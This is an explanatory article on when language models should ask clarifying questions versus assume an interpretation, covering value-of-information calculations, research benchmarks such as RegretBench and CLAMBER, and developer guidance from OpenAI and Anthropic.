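# Asking clarifying questions versus silently assuming an interpretation in language models

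## Ambiguous requests and the ways a model can answer them

Requests to a language model often have more than one plausible reading, or leave out something the model needs to do the job well. The model can ask what the person meant, or it can pick a reading and carry on, with or without telling the person. Researchers have studied this choice in question answering and, more recently, in agents, which are models that work through long tasks by running programs, editing files and using other tools.

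If a model guesses wrong, it answers a question the person didn't ask, and a wrong guess early in a long task can undermine all the work that follows. Asking takes the person's time and attention, and too many questions reduce their trust. Models tend to guess. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) finds that they recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

### One question, five replies

The question "Who won the US Open?", typed in December 2026, could refer to tennis or golf. In tennis, Alexander Zverev won the men's singles (CBS News, *Alexander Zverev wins U.S. Open, beating Ben Shelton*, 2026) and Elena Rybakina won the women's (CBS News, *Elena Rybakina bests defending champion Aryna Sabalenka*, 2026). Wyndham Clark won the golf tournament. The question also leaves out the year, though most people who do that probably mean the latest tournament.

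A model that has all these facts can reply in at least five ways.

| Kind of reply | Example |
|---|---|
| Silent assumption | "Alexander Zverev." |
| Stated assumption | "Assuming you mean this year's men's singles in tennis, Alexander Zverev." |
| List of answers | "In tennis, Alexander Zverev (men) and Elena Rybakina (women). In golf, Wyndham Clark." |
| Clarifying question | "Do you mean the tennis or the golf?" |
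| Abstention | "I can't tell which winner you want, so I can't answer." |

Silently assuming an interpretation is the quickest way to answer, and it serves the user well if the guess is right. If the guess is wrong, the harm depends on whether the user notices. A tennis fan who sees Zverev's name can tell which tournament the model picked, but someone settling a bet about golf who doesn't know the players may well accept the wrong name.

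Stating the assumption removes most of that danger and adds only a few words. A user who meant golf can correct the model in the next message, having lost only the time it takes to read one line. A wrong assumption wastes more time on larger tasks, however, because the user sees an assumption stated at the top of a forty-page analysis only after the model has written all forty pages.

A list works well here because three names fit on a line. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, train a model to reply this way, with each reading next to its answer. They allow at most five readings and suggest that a clarifying question may suit requests with more. In one of their examples, a film database gets the request "Show horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers. Each reading needs its own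 database query, so a model can't combine the answers into one reply and has to write out both or choose one.

A clarifying question is one whose answer should change what the model does next. "Do you mean the tennis or the golf?" is a clarifying question, but "Do you follow tennis?" is not if the model will name Zverev whatever the user answers. A model over-asks when it asks a question whose answer won't change what it does, or when it asks about a request that was already clear.

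Abstention means declining to answer, without necessarily asking for the missing information. It has its own research tradition, called selective prediction, in which a system withholds its least confident answers or passes them to a person. Abstention protects the user from a wrong answer but leaves them to work out what was unclear and how to rephrase it.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), which studies agents that research a topic and write it up, sorts replies more coarsely, into three categories: the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and proceeded, or showed no sign of recognising that anything was unclear. Silent assumptions fall into the last category. The label describes only the text of the reply, so a model that detected both readings and silently picked one gets the same label as a model that never detected the second.

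### Ambiguity, underspecification and ignorance

An ambiguous request has two or more plausible readings that call for different answers. If all the readings lead to the same answer, there is no need to choose between them. An underspecified request has a clear goal but leaves out details that the model needs to meet it. The two problems often occur together. For example, "Who won the US Open?" is ambiguous about the sport and underspecified about the year.

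Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a method for removing details from agents' tasks, draw much the same line. In their account each reading of an ambiguous request leads to a different answer that could be complete in itself, while an underspecified request is one that nobody can carry out until the missing information arrives. They sort the missing information by what it concerns:

- the goal ("Write the summary", with no word on the reader or the length)
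- a constraint ("Book a reasonable flight", with no budget)
- an input ("Use the latest dataset", with no location)
- the context ("Send the report to the team", when there are several teams)

The last example could be classified as underspecified, because the team's name is missing, or as ambiguous, because "the team" could refer to several things. *Who is the richest club in the championship?* (2026) classifies words with several meanings, and phrases with several possible referents, as underspecification. A figure for "underspecified questions" in one study may therefore include requests that would count as ambiguous in another.

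*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines underspecification formally. Ω is the set of all complete situations that fit what the user has said so far, and Y is what the user wants to know. The request is underspecified if Y takes two or more values across the situations in Ω. The degree of underspecification, k, is the smallest number of further facts that would determine Y, whatever those facts turned out to be.

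Their example is a guessing game. The player knows that the animal can swim, which leaves a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. The player can tell all four apart by learning whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers. No smaller set of facts is enough, so k = 3. A particular game may end sooner, for example if the player asks about gills first and the answer is yes, which leaves only the shark.

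The definition is clear-cut because we can list the possible situations in a game or a logic puzzle in advance. Nobody can do that for a request like "Write the summary", so a person has to judge which details matter.

A model can also be unsure of an answer because it lacks the information. For example, a model that has training data ending in 2025 and no web search cannot name the 2026 winner in either sport, even if the user specifies tennis. A model with the full record of both tournaments could name the winner in either sport, and would only need one word from the user to identify which sport they meant.

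Zhang and Choi (2023), in *Clarify When Necessary*, use two terms from statistics for uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, while aleatoric uncertainty comes from the question itself, often because it is ambiguous. A clarifying question is useful when aleatoric uncertainty is high and epistemic uncertainty is low. But both can look the same in a model's answers. If a researcher asks a model the same question ten times and gets several different names, the variation alone does not show whether the model lacks knowledge or the question is ambiguous.

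Ambiguity also comes in degrees. "She's from Boston" could refer to Boston, Georgia, as Zhang and Choi point out, but it hardly ever does, and an assistant that asked which Boston was meant would be a nuisance. Whether to ask therefore depends not only on the number of readings but also on how likely each one is and how much harm a wrong guess would do. A value-of-information calculation weighs these factors against the burden of asking.

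### How people settle what was meant

People meet the same problem in conversation and mostly deal with it without noticing. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term "grounding" for the process by which people in a conversation make sure they have understood one another before they build on what was said. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She says "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On Clark and Brennan's account, Alan had not managed to ask his question until Barbara had shown that she understood it.

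People aim for understanding that is "sufficient for current purposes" rather than perfect, so the standard depends on the purpose. A rough idea of who did what is enough for gossip, but a telephone number has to be right to the digit. In a set of British calls to directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, customers repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. Two people in the same conversation can also have different standards, as when a father keeps checking whether his five-year-old has understood an instruction long after the child feels sure of it.

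Clark and Brennan add that speakers try to minimize the total work both parties do, from the start of a remark until both accept that the listener has understood it. A speaker will therefore often offer a rough phrase and let the listener help finish it, because composing a flawless one alone would take more work overall. On this view, a user who makes a vague request may expect the assistant to ask what they mean, as a person would, rather than being careless, but this strategy fails if the assistant never asks.

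The same reasoning is also a reason not to ask too many questions in writing. Switching speakers is quick face to face but slower over a keyboard. Comparing telephones, email and letters, Clark and Brennan observe that people try to do more within each turn when switching takes more effort. If this also holds for chat assistants, it favours stating an assumption or giving a short list over asking a question when the matter is minor.

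Clark and Brennan's account of grounding mostly concerns speakers who know what they mean, but library readers often don't quite know. For *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries*, Taylor (1968) recorded interviews of 60 to 90 minutes with librarians in specialist libraries about how they find out what a reader wants. He described four levels of a question. It starts as a need that the reader feels but cannot express, then becomes a rambling description in the reader's mind, and then a formal statement. Finally, the reader recasts it to fit what the library seems likely to hold. Librarians hear this last version, which Taylor called the compromised need, and their skill lies in working back from it to what the reader wants.

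The librarians wanted to know the subject, the reader's background, what the reader already knew about where to look and what sort of answer the reader would accept. Most of them felt strongly that the reader's purpose was critical. One reader asked for a copy of *Aviation Week* but was in fact working on a broad company proposal on commercial aviation. A request for an address in a directory became a search on molds. Taylor concluded that an inquiry is better seen as a description of an area of doubt, open to negotiation, than as a command.

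His evidence consists of interviews and anecdotes, and he wrote that no quantitative data on the process existed, so he could not say how often a reader's first question was the wrong one. The cases still show a limit of every approach in the table above except the clarifying question. The wording of "a copy of *Aviation Week*" is clear, so a model could list every reading of it and never arrive at a company proposal unless it asked what the magazine was for.

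### How a model learns to reply

Whether a model asks, assumes or abstains depends a good deal on its training, which has several stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text, and it gains most of its knowledge this way. It does not yet behave like an assistant, and if someone types in a question, it may well continue with more questions, as if writing a quiz.

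Developers then fine-tune the model on example dialogues in which an assistant replies as they would like it to. They train the model to produce the assistant's side, still by predicting the next word, so it picks up the habits in the examples. If the assistant in the examples always answers immediately, the model will tend to do so too.

After that come preference labels. The model writes two replies to the same prompt, and a person, or sometimes another model, judges which is better. From many such judgements developers can train a reward model, which gives any reply a score meant to predict what the judges would have thought. They then adjust the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. (Some methods leave out the reward model and train on the pairs directly.)

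Reinforcement learning adjusts a model by scoring its attempts, and the score need not come from anyone's preferences. A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as whether a final answer matches a stored one or whether a program passes its tests. For database questions, Saparina and Lapata run the model's query and compare its result with that of a reference query, scoring 1 if the results are the same and 0 if they differ. Such checks are consistent and take few resources, but they need a stored answer or a test.

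A raw score says little until one knows how hard the prompt was. On an easy prompt nearly every reply earns a 1, and there is not much to learn from one more. Group-relative training deals with this by sampling several replies to one prompt and comparing each with the group's average. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the best-known version, reply number *i* with reward *r*ᵢ counts for

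Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Saparina and Lapata use a variant of GRPO and sample 16 replies per prompt. If 4 of the 16 pass a check and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing reply then counts for about +1.73 and each failing one for about −0.58, so training makes the 4 more likely and the 12 less likely. If all 16 earn the same score, each reply's difference from the average is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Saparina and Lapata's variant leaves such prompts out.

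This leaves open what should be scored. Single-turn training scores each reply immediately and ignores what might have happened later in the conversation. Suppose the stored answer to "Who won the US Open?" is "Alexander Zverev". The reply "Do you mean the tennis or the golf?" does not contain that name, so it scores 0, the same as a wrong name.

The alternative is to continue the conversation and score the outcome. If the user replies that they meant the men's tennis and the model names Zverev, the check gives 1, and the clarifying question gets a share of the credit. This takes much more work. Developers need someone to play the user thousands of times, often a simulated user (a second language model that knows the intended meaning), and a rule for dividing the credit among the turns.

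Even then the final answer can mislead, because a model that asked nothing useful may still guess right. Huang and colleagues therefore score the conversation separately from the answer by checking whether the facts the model gathered leave only one possible value of Y.

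## When a clarifying question is worth its cost

A clarifying question is worth asking if the user's answer is likely to improve the result by more than the question costs. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, write it for a question *q* as

V(q) = Eₒ[ max_y E(U(y) | o) ] − max_y E(U(y))

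Here *y* is anything the model might produce, U(y) is how good it would be for the user, *o* is an answer the user might give, and E is an average weighted by probability. To get the term before the minus sign, take each answer the user might give, find the best the model could do after hearing it, and average the results. The term after the minus sign is the best the model can do without asking. The model should ask if V(q) is greater than the cost of asking.

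V(q) is never negative for a model that reasons well, because if the answer is useless, the model can still do what it would have done without asking. If questions had no cost, such a model would lose nothing by asking about everything, so the argument against asking too many questions depends on their cost.

Suppose a request has two readings, with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time once it knows which one the user meant. A correct answer is worth 1 and any other answer 0. A model that assumes the more likely reading scores 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 on average. A model that asks scores 0.90 minus a penalty for asking, so asking is better if the penalty is less than 0.36.

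If the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.05, guessing scores 0.855 and the advantage of asking falls to 0.045. Even a small annoyance could outweigh that.

In general, the gain from asking is a(1 − p), where *p* is the probability of the likelier reading and *a* is the model's accuracy once it knows the reading. Asking therefore helps little when the model is unlikely to answer correctly even after clarification. If the two readings are split 60:40, a model with 30% accuracy gains 0.12 from asking, while one with 90% accuracy gains 0.36.

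Zhang and Choi measured how much clarification helps with ambiguous factual questions. When they counted every reading of a question equally, clarification raised the accuracy of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, from 22.7% to 40.8%. When they used the readings that people had originally settled on, which were often the obvious ones, accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.8%, a smaller gain because guessing already worked fairly well. Both gains are optimistic because the model that wrote the clarifying questions was given a list of the possible readings.

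### When a wrong guess does damage

Some wrong guesses leave the user worse off than no answer, unlike those in the example above, which are merely useless. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files.

Let *d* be the damage from acting on the wrong reading, relative to the value of a correct answer. If the two readings have probabilities of 60% and 40%, guessing has an expected score of 0.54 − 0.4*d*. The table shows the largest penalty for asking at which a question is still worthwhile.

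| Probability of the likelier reading | No damage (d = 0) | d = 1 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 | 0.095 | 0.545 |

With d = 10, asking about a request that is 95% clear is worth more than asking about a harmless request split 60:40 between two readings. An assistant should therefore check which files the user wants to delete even when it is fairly sure, but it might reasonably guess which tennis player the user means even when it is much less sure.

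The figure of 0.90 takes into account that the model can also do nothing, which scores 0. At 60:40 and d = 10, guessing scores −3.46, so a model that can't ask should do nothing. Asking gains 0.90 over that.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, Horvitz (1999) examined how software should choose between acting, asking and doing nothing when the user hasn't requested help. His test case was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or do nothing.

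Each option has one utility if the user wants the appointment and another if they don't. Horvitz gives no figures for these utilities, so the ones below are invented. Here *p* is the probability that the user wants the appointment.

| Option | User wants it | User doesn't | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the calendar | 1 | 0 | p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 + 0.2p |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 1 | 1 − 0.8p |

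With these numbers, LookOut should do nothing if p is below 0.4, ask if p is between 0.4 and 0.75, and open the calendar if p is above 0.75. The same two thresholds would work for a chat assistant deciding whether to act on a vague hint.

The thresholds depend on the circumstances. Horvitz notes that an unwanted calendar window bothers people more when they are absorbed in another task, and less when they have a large screen. Suppose a larger screen raises the utility of an unwanted window from 0 to 0.4. LookOut should then act whenever p is above 0.5, and ask only when p is between 0.4 and 0.5. If the utility rises to 0.5, asking is never the best option.

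Designers can therefore reduce the need for questions by making mistakes less harmful. Several of Horvitz's twelve principles address this, including one that recommends doing less, but doing it correctly, under uncertainty. If LookOut couldn't determine the day and time of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most relevant week and left the user to do the rest.

LookOut's questions were also little burden to the user. If the user was busy and ignored one, it went away by itself, and LookOut waited less time for an answer when it estimated that the user was unlikely to want help. A chat assistant that replies with only a question burdens the user more, because they get no help until they answer.

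### Choosing which question to ask

LookOut had only one or two things to ask about, whereas a language model can ask about anything. Pranav M R and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a picture of a family having breakfast. The model could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. The table matters more if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, even though the food might seem the obvious thing to ask about.

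*Learning to Ask Good Questions* (Rao and Daumé, 2018) ranks questions by the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), using posts from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In one example, someone needs help with a setting on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. A useful reply is "What version of Ubuntu do you have?" Asking about the make of the wifi card is less useful because the answer probably won't matter. Asking whether the person has a specific release on a specific type of processor is also poor, because a "no" would rule out very little.

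Their score for a question is

EVPI(q) = Σₐ P(a | post, q) × U(post + a)

P is the probability of getting answer *a*, and U is how much more complete the post would be with that answer added. The system finds the ten posts most similar to the given post, including the post itself. It uses the questions people asked about those posts as candidates and the replies as possible answers. One neural network estimates P and another estimates U.

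Rao and Daumé leave out the value of acting immediately. This doesn't affect the ranking, because they would subtract the same value from every question's score. But without that value or a penalty for asking, the score doesn't help decide whether to ask at all.

Rao and Daumé collected 77,097 posts, each with a clarifying question and its answer, and tested the system on 500 of them. For each test post, two experts picked the best of ten candidate questions and marked any others they thought acceptable. In 27.7% of cases, the EVPI system's first choice was a question that at least one expert had picked as best. The figure was 25.2% for a similar neural network that used the same information without the EVPI calculation, and 17.5% for random choice. When they removed the original question from the candidates, the differences between the neural networks were no longer statistically significant,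 so the results are weak evidence that the EVPI calculation itself helps.

The experts agreed only slightly more than chance on which question was best, scoring 0.15 on a scale where 0 is agreement by chance and 1 is complete agreement. They agreed much more on which questions were acceptable, scoring 0.58, and for half the posts both experts accepted more than three of the ten. There was often no single right question, so a system could do well just by avoiding the useless ones.

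### Estimating how unclear a request is

The worked example took the probability of each reading as given. In practice, the model has to estimate these probabilities and distinguish uncertainty about what the user meant from uncertainty about the facts. Zhang and Choi's method, Intent-Sim, separates the two by having the model answer its own clarifying question.

1. The model writes a clarifying question about the request.
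2. It then plays the user and answers that question ten times, with some randomness in the wording and content.
3. A smaller model compares the answers in pairs, and treats two as equivalent if either one implies the other.
4. The program groups the equivalent answers. The share of answers in each group is its estimate of how likely that reading is.
5. It calculates the entropy of those shares, H = −Σ P log₂ P, which is zero if all ten answers agree and rises as they spread more evenly over more readings.

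For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model's clarifying question was whether the user meant awards won or nominations. The simulated answers were 80% for awards won and 20% for nominations, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. For a request to translate "There, on the trunk" into French, 60% of the answers took "trunk" to mean the back of a car and 40% a large box, which gives 0.97 bits. An even split between two readings would give 1 bit. Producing the Grammy figure doesn't require the number of awards Houston won, so a model's ignorance of the facts should not raise it.

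Zhang and Choi tested the method by letting it choose only a fixed share of requests to clarify, say 10%, and measuring how much of the improvement from clarifying every request it achieved. Choosing 10% of requests at random would achieve about 10% of that improvement. They tried the method on question answering, translation, and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

Intent-Sim did best on the sentence-judging task with the smaller of two LLaMA-2 models, where clarifying 10% of requests achieved 24% of the available improvement. On question answering with the same model, it achieved 6%, which is worse than chance.

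With GPT-3 on question answering, it captured 17% from a budget of 10% and 49% from a budget of 30%. A simpler method, which measured the spread of the model's final answers without separating the two kinds of doubt, captured the same shares, so separating them brought no benefit, at least on this test.

Zhang and Choi also measured how often each method ranked a request that clarification would help above one that it wouldn't. On this measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Intent-Sim scored between 0.50 and 0.63 and came first in four of the six combinations of model and task. The models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence of how well the method would work with current ones.

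Even with a better model, entropy would not measure the stakes. A 60:40 split between two styles of heading has the same entropy as a 60:40 split between archiving a folder and deleting it. To decide whether to ask, a system would have to combine the probabilities with an estimate of the harm from a wrong guess.

### Scoring the whole conversation

One answer often leaves something unclear, so the model has to decide again whether to ask or to stop and reply. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *One More Turn, Less Regret*, built a benchmark called RegretBench to score the whole series of decisions. Each test has an ambiguous request, a list of possible meanings and a simulated user who has one of them in mind. The model can ask up to five rounds of questions in its own words before it answers. Its reward is

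R = U − C − P

U is 1 if the model ends up with the right meaning and 0 otherwise. C is a deduction for every token (a word or piece of a word) the model produces. P is a penalty for things like asking about something irrelevant or carrying on after the meaning is clear.

Regret is the reward a reference planner would earn minus the reward the model earned. The planner is a program that chooses its questions from a list of the differences between the possible meanings. Ta and colleagues divide the regret by the planner's advantage over the best strategy of answering immediately. A normalised regret of 0 means the model did as well as the planner, 1 means it did only as well as the best strategy of answering immediately, and anything above 1 means it did worse than that strategy.

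The table shows four of the models they tested on factual questions with a cooperative user.

| Model | Found the right meaning | Average turns | Reward | Normalised regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.9% | 1.38 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.3% | 1.20 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 79.5% | 2.14 | 0.44 | 0.97 |
| K2-Think V2 | 74.5% | 4.08 | −4.24 | 8.75 |

GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout found the right meaning almost equally often, but Scout took nearly twice as many turns and asked more unhelpful questions. After deductions, its reward was hardly higher than if it had answered immediately. K2-Think V2 found the right meaning in three-quarters of its conversations, but it used so many tokens that its reward was far below zero.

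The models did worse with less helpful users. When the simulated user gave vague answers, Qwen 3.5 Flash needed an average of 1.98 turns instead of 1.07, and its normalised regret rose from 0.75 to 0.96. When the user contradicted themselves, regret rose to 1.00, so asking questions no longer had a net benefit. Llama 4 Maverick was less affected. It found the right meaning about 77% of the time with all three kinds of user, but needed more turns with the vague and contradictory ones.

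Product search was harder still. The user's request could match several products, and the model had to find out which one they wanted. Llama 4 Maverick had a normalised regret of 0.99, Qwen 3.5 Flash 1.07 and Grok 4.1 Fast 2.01. None of the three gained much from asking, and Grok would have done considerably better by recommending a product straight away.

These scores depend heavily on two choices that Ta and colleagues made. They removed requests with one dominant meaning, and they made each remaining meaning equally likely to be the user's. Both choices make asking look more valuable than it would be for ordinary requests. The planner's reward, calculated by adding a model's reward to its regret, is about 0.998 out of a possible 1. A model that loses reward for every word of a real conversation could hardly match that, so a normalised regret of 0.5 is less bad than it sounds.

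### The case for assuming

In January 2026, OpenAI shortened the thinking time of ChatGPT's reasoning model on two settings because it had observed that users preferred faster responses, according to the company's *Model Release Notes*. A clarifying question can delay the answer by much longer than a few seconds of thinking, since the user has to read it, reply and wait again. But the preference for faster responses is only indirect evidence about clarifying questions, because someone who dislikes a slow answer might still prefer it to a wrong one.

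Suppose a fraction *g* of users give up instead of replying, and that they get nothing. In the worked example, asking then scores 0.9(1 − g), ignoring its other drawbacks, and guessing scores 0.9p. Asking is better only if g is smaller than 1 − p, the probability that the guess picks the wrong reading. At 60:40, this means fewer than 40% of users can give up, and at 95:5 the limit falls to 5%.

Data from successful exchanges can hide how often people leave after being asked a clarifying question. Rao and Daumé's dataset, for example, includes only posts whose authors answered the question, so it can't show how many never came back.

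The best argument for assuming is that a model can say what it has assumed. Suppose it answers on the likelier reading, states that reading, and lets users who meant something else correct it at a cost of *k*. If they all notice, the average score at 60:40 is

0.54 + 0.4 × (0.90 − k) = 0.90 − 0.4k

Asking scores 0.90 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty for asking a question. If correcting an assumption takes the user as much effort as answering a question, stating the assumption is better, because only 40% of users need to make a correction. Asking is better only if a correction takes more than 2.5 times as much effort as an answer. With a 95:5 split, it would have to take more than 20 times as much.

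Short answers are easy to correct, so stating an assumption should usually work better than asking a question. On long tasks, where a correction means redoing the work, a model can reduce this rework by showing its plan before it starts. OpenAI added something like this to ChatGPT in March 2026, when GPT-5.4 Thinking began outlining its approach so that users could correct it while the model was still working.

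This argument fails if users don't read the assumption. If half of the users who meant the other reading miss it, the score falls to 0.72 − 0.2k, and asking is better as long as a question lowers the score by less than 0.18 + 0.2k. The argument also fails if the model has already done something irreversible, such as sending an email.

A model that asks better questions may have less reason to assume an interpretation. In a preregistered study with 76 people, Pranav M R and colleagues found that a model trained to ask more useful questions helped users get closer to a target image while asking fewer questions.

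### Where the rule is hard to apply

The cost of a question is the hardest number to obtain. Zhang and Choi avoid estimating it by fixing how many questions a system may ask. Ta and colleagues measure it by the model's tokens, which are easy to count but leave out the user's effort. "Do you mean the tennis or the golf?" and "Which of your insurance policies covers this?" are about the same length, but someone might answer the first immediately and spend half an hour looking for the paperwork to answer the second.

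The burden of a clarifying question also varies from person to person. Zhang and Choi point out that some users value speed more and others value carefulness more, and that a system should probably ask more when the stakes are high and less when time is short. LookOut let its users adjust the utilities or set the two thresholds directly. Most people would not want to fill in a table of utilities before using a chatbot, but an instruction such as "check with me before you buy anything" gives a model much the same information.

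A model may also have the wrong probabilities. Suppose it estimates that a request is 95:5 when the true split is 60:40, and that asking a question lowers the score by 0.1. It calculates that asking would gain only 0.045, so it guesses and scores 0.54, when asking would have scored 0.80. The formula can't correct this error because it relies on the model's estimates. It also leaves out the user's real purpose if that isn't among the model's candidate readings, as with the library reader who asked for *Aviation Week*.

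Evaluating questions one at a time can also miss the value of asking them together. Some towns let drivers park only on the odd-numbered side of a street on odd dates, and only on the even-numbered side on even dates. Suppose a user in such a town asks, "Can I park outside my aunt's house on her birthday?" The model knows neither the house number nor the date. If it learns only one of them, the chance that parking is allowed is still about 50%, so neither question is worth asking alone. Asking both raises the model's chance of a correct answer from 50% to 100%.

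In the parking example, a model that looked only one question ahead would never ask the first question. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that, in general, a question may be worth asking because its answer makes a later question useful. Planning over the whole conversation would fully solve the problem, but it soon becomes complicated as the number of possible questions and answers grows. In this example, the model can more easily ask for the house number and the date in the same message.

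### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* bases its advice on most of the same considerations, though without a formula. An assistant that can't tell what the user wants should try to give "a robust answer or a safe guess" and, where it makes sense, state its assumptions and ask clarifying questions. It should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid trivial questions. For a chat about tennis, this advice is close to the worked example's conclusion that an assistant should go with the likely reading when a mistake would do little harm.

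The advice is more cautious for agents. When an agent is unsure of the user's goals, OpenAI wants it to limit the expected "irreversible costs that could arise from a misunderstanding". In one example, a user tells the assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the approved reply, the assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. Archiving reduces the damage from a mistake, so the assistant has less need to ask further questions.

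In another example, a user asks the assistant to book a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the assistant lists its plan and asks for corrections. The list includes its assumptions that the user prefers non-stop flights and has a total budget of $4,000. The user can approve the whole list with one word, which is much less work than answering a separate question about each item.

OpenAI also mentions a drawback that the calculations above omit. If an assistant asks users to confirm trivial actions too often, they may get into the habit of approving everything. Unnecessary questions can then make later, more important ones less useful, because users have stopped reading them.

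The *Model Spec* gives no thresholds, so a model has to judge what counts as trivial and when a question is appropriate. The wording here is from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document in December 2025 and August 2026 but mentioned no change to the rules on clarification in its summaries of those revisions.

Anthropic generally leaves even more to the model's judgement. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), it writes that it usually prefers good values and judgement to "strict rules and decision procedures", and that it wants its model Claude to understand a situation well enough to work out suitable rules for itself. A fixed threshold for asking would be one such decision procedure. Relying on judgement allows for differences between users and tasks that a single threshold would miss, but it makes it harder for outsiders to check whether Claude asked when it should have.

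## How ambiguous requests are collected and labelled

To test whether models ask clarifying questions at the right times, researchers need requests they know to be ambiguous and a list of what each one could mean. They can either find requests that people interpret differently and write down the interpretations, or take complete requests and remove known details. The labels determine which replies count as mistakes, so a model that sensibly answers a clear request loses marks if that request was wrongly labelled "ambiguous".

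### Real questions with several answers

*AmbigQA* (Min et al., 2020) started with 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google. An earlier dataset, Natural Questions, already had an answer from Wikipedia for each one. Paid annotators then searched Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When they found more than one, they wrote a version of the question for each answer, changing as few words as possible.

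One question asks when the film *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* came out. It premiered in London on 4 November 2001 and opened in cinemas on 16 November, so the annotators wrote one question about the premiere and another about the cinema release. In a sample of 100 items, 39% involved an unclear event like this one. Another 23% involved a shared name, such as Clay Matthews, the name of a father and son who both played American football.

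About 56% of the questions in the test set have more than one answer, compared with about half in the development set and 47% in the training set. The test set contains more difficult questions. Each training question had only one annotator, while each development and test question had two, plus a third person who checked their work, so the share of ambiguous questions depends partly on how thoroughly annotators search for answers. The paired annotators often found different answers. Their lists scored 60.8 out of 100 for agreement, on a measure that falls when a list misses an answer or adds an extra one.

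Much of this ambiguity doesn't show in the wording. A classifier given only the question predicted whether it was ambiguous with 67% accuracy, compared with 60% for always choosing the more common label. The people who typed these questions probably didn't know there was a second answer.

AmbigQA also leaves out some of the least clear questions, because annotators could skip any that seemed too ambiguous, such as "When did the new tax cuts go into effect?"

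The dataset has no clarifying questions, because Min and colleagues wanted systems to list all the answers at once. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) introduced a version with 5,653 ambiguous questions and a clarifying question for each. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted the clarifying questions, and people corrected them when needed.

### Search topics with several facets

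People often type only a word or two into a search engine. *Asking Clarifying Questions in Open-Domain Information-Seeking Conversations* (2019) introduced Qulac, a dataset that covers 198 search topics from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. Each topic has several facets, the different things a searcher might want to know.

Crowdworkers wrote clarifying questions for each topic. The researchers checked which facets these questions covered and collected more where needed. Workers then answered each question as if they were interested in one particular facet. This produced 762 topic-facet pairs, an average of 3.85 facets per topic, and over 10,000 question-answer pairs, according to *Guided Transformer* (2020).

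ClariQ, from *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (2021), rephrases 300 TREC topics as things a person might say to an assistant. The search "worm" becomes "I'm looking for information on worm". One user might mean the animal and another malicious software, so they would answer the question "Do you mean the animal?" differently.

Qulac treats each facet as the need of a different user, so a facet few users want gets its own entry just as a popular one does. Some of its topics are broad rather than ambiguous. TREC calls these topics "faceted", and a short overview might serve many of the users who search for them without a clarifying question.

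### CLAMBER's eight categories

For *CLAMBER*, Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2024) assembled about 12,000 requests, drawing on earlier datasets, including AmbigQA, and using GPT-4 to write some of the requests and clarifying questions. They sorted the ambiguous requests into eight categories.

| Category | What is unclear | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | A name the model doesn't know | "Find the price of Samsung Chromecast." |
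| Contradiction | Which rule the user's examples follow | A sorting task with examples that fit two rules |
| Lexical | A term with several meanings | "Tell me about the source of Nile." |
| Semantic | Who or what a word refers to | "When did he land on the moon?" |
| Whom | Personal details | "Suggest me some gifts for my mother." |
| When | The time | "How many goals did Argentina score in the World Cup?" |
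| Where | The place | "Tell me how to reach New York." |
| What | Any other detail | "Real name of gwen stacy in spiderman?" |

Many of these requests, like the one about gifts, are underspecified rather than ambiguous. The "unfamiliar" category mostly contains questions that the model lacks the knowledge to answer, such as one about the habitat of "inyidiidae", an invented species. A model might reasonably ask whether the name is a misspelling, but the question doesn't have two readings.

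The lexical example is doubtful too. It counts as ambiguous because there is a board game called *Source of the Nile*, but very few people who ask about the source of the Nile mean the game.

Zhang, Qin and colleagues tested five models on a sample of these requests. In the simplest version of the test, the model had to begin its reply with either "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is". ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, chose correctly 54% of the time, averaged across four styles of prompt. The other four models, versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, averaged between 46% and 52%. The sample was roughly balanced between clear and ambiguous requests, so random guessing would have scored about 50%.

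Prompting ChatGPT to analyse the ambiguity first raised its score only from 54% to 57%. With the simplest prompt, the smaller models classified most requests as ambiguous, including the clear ones.

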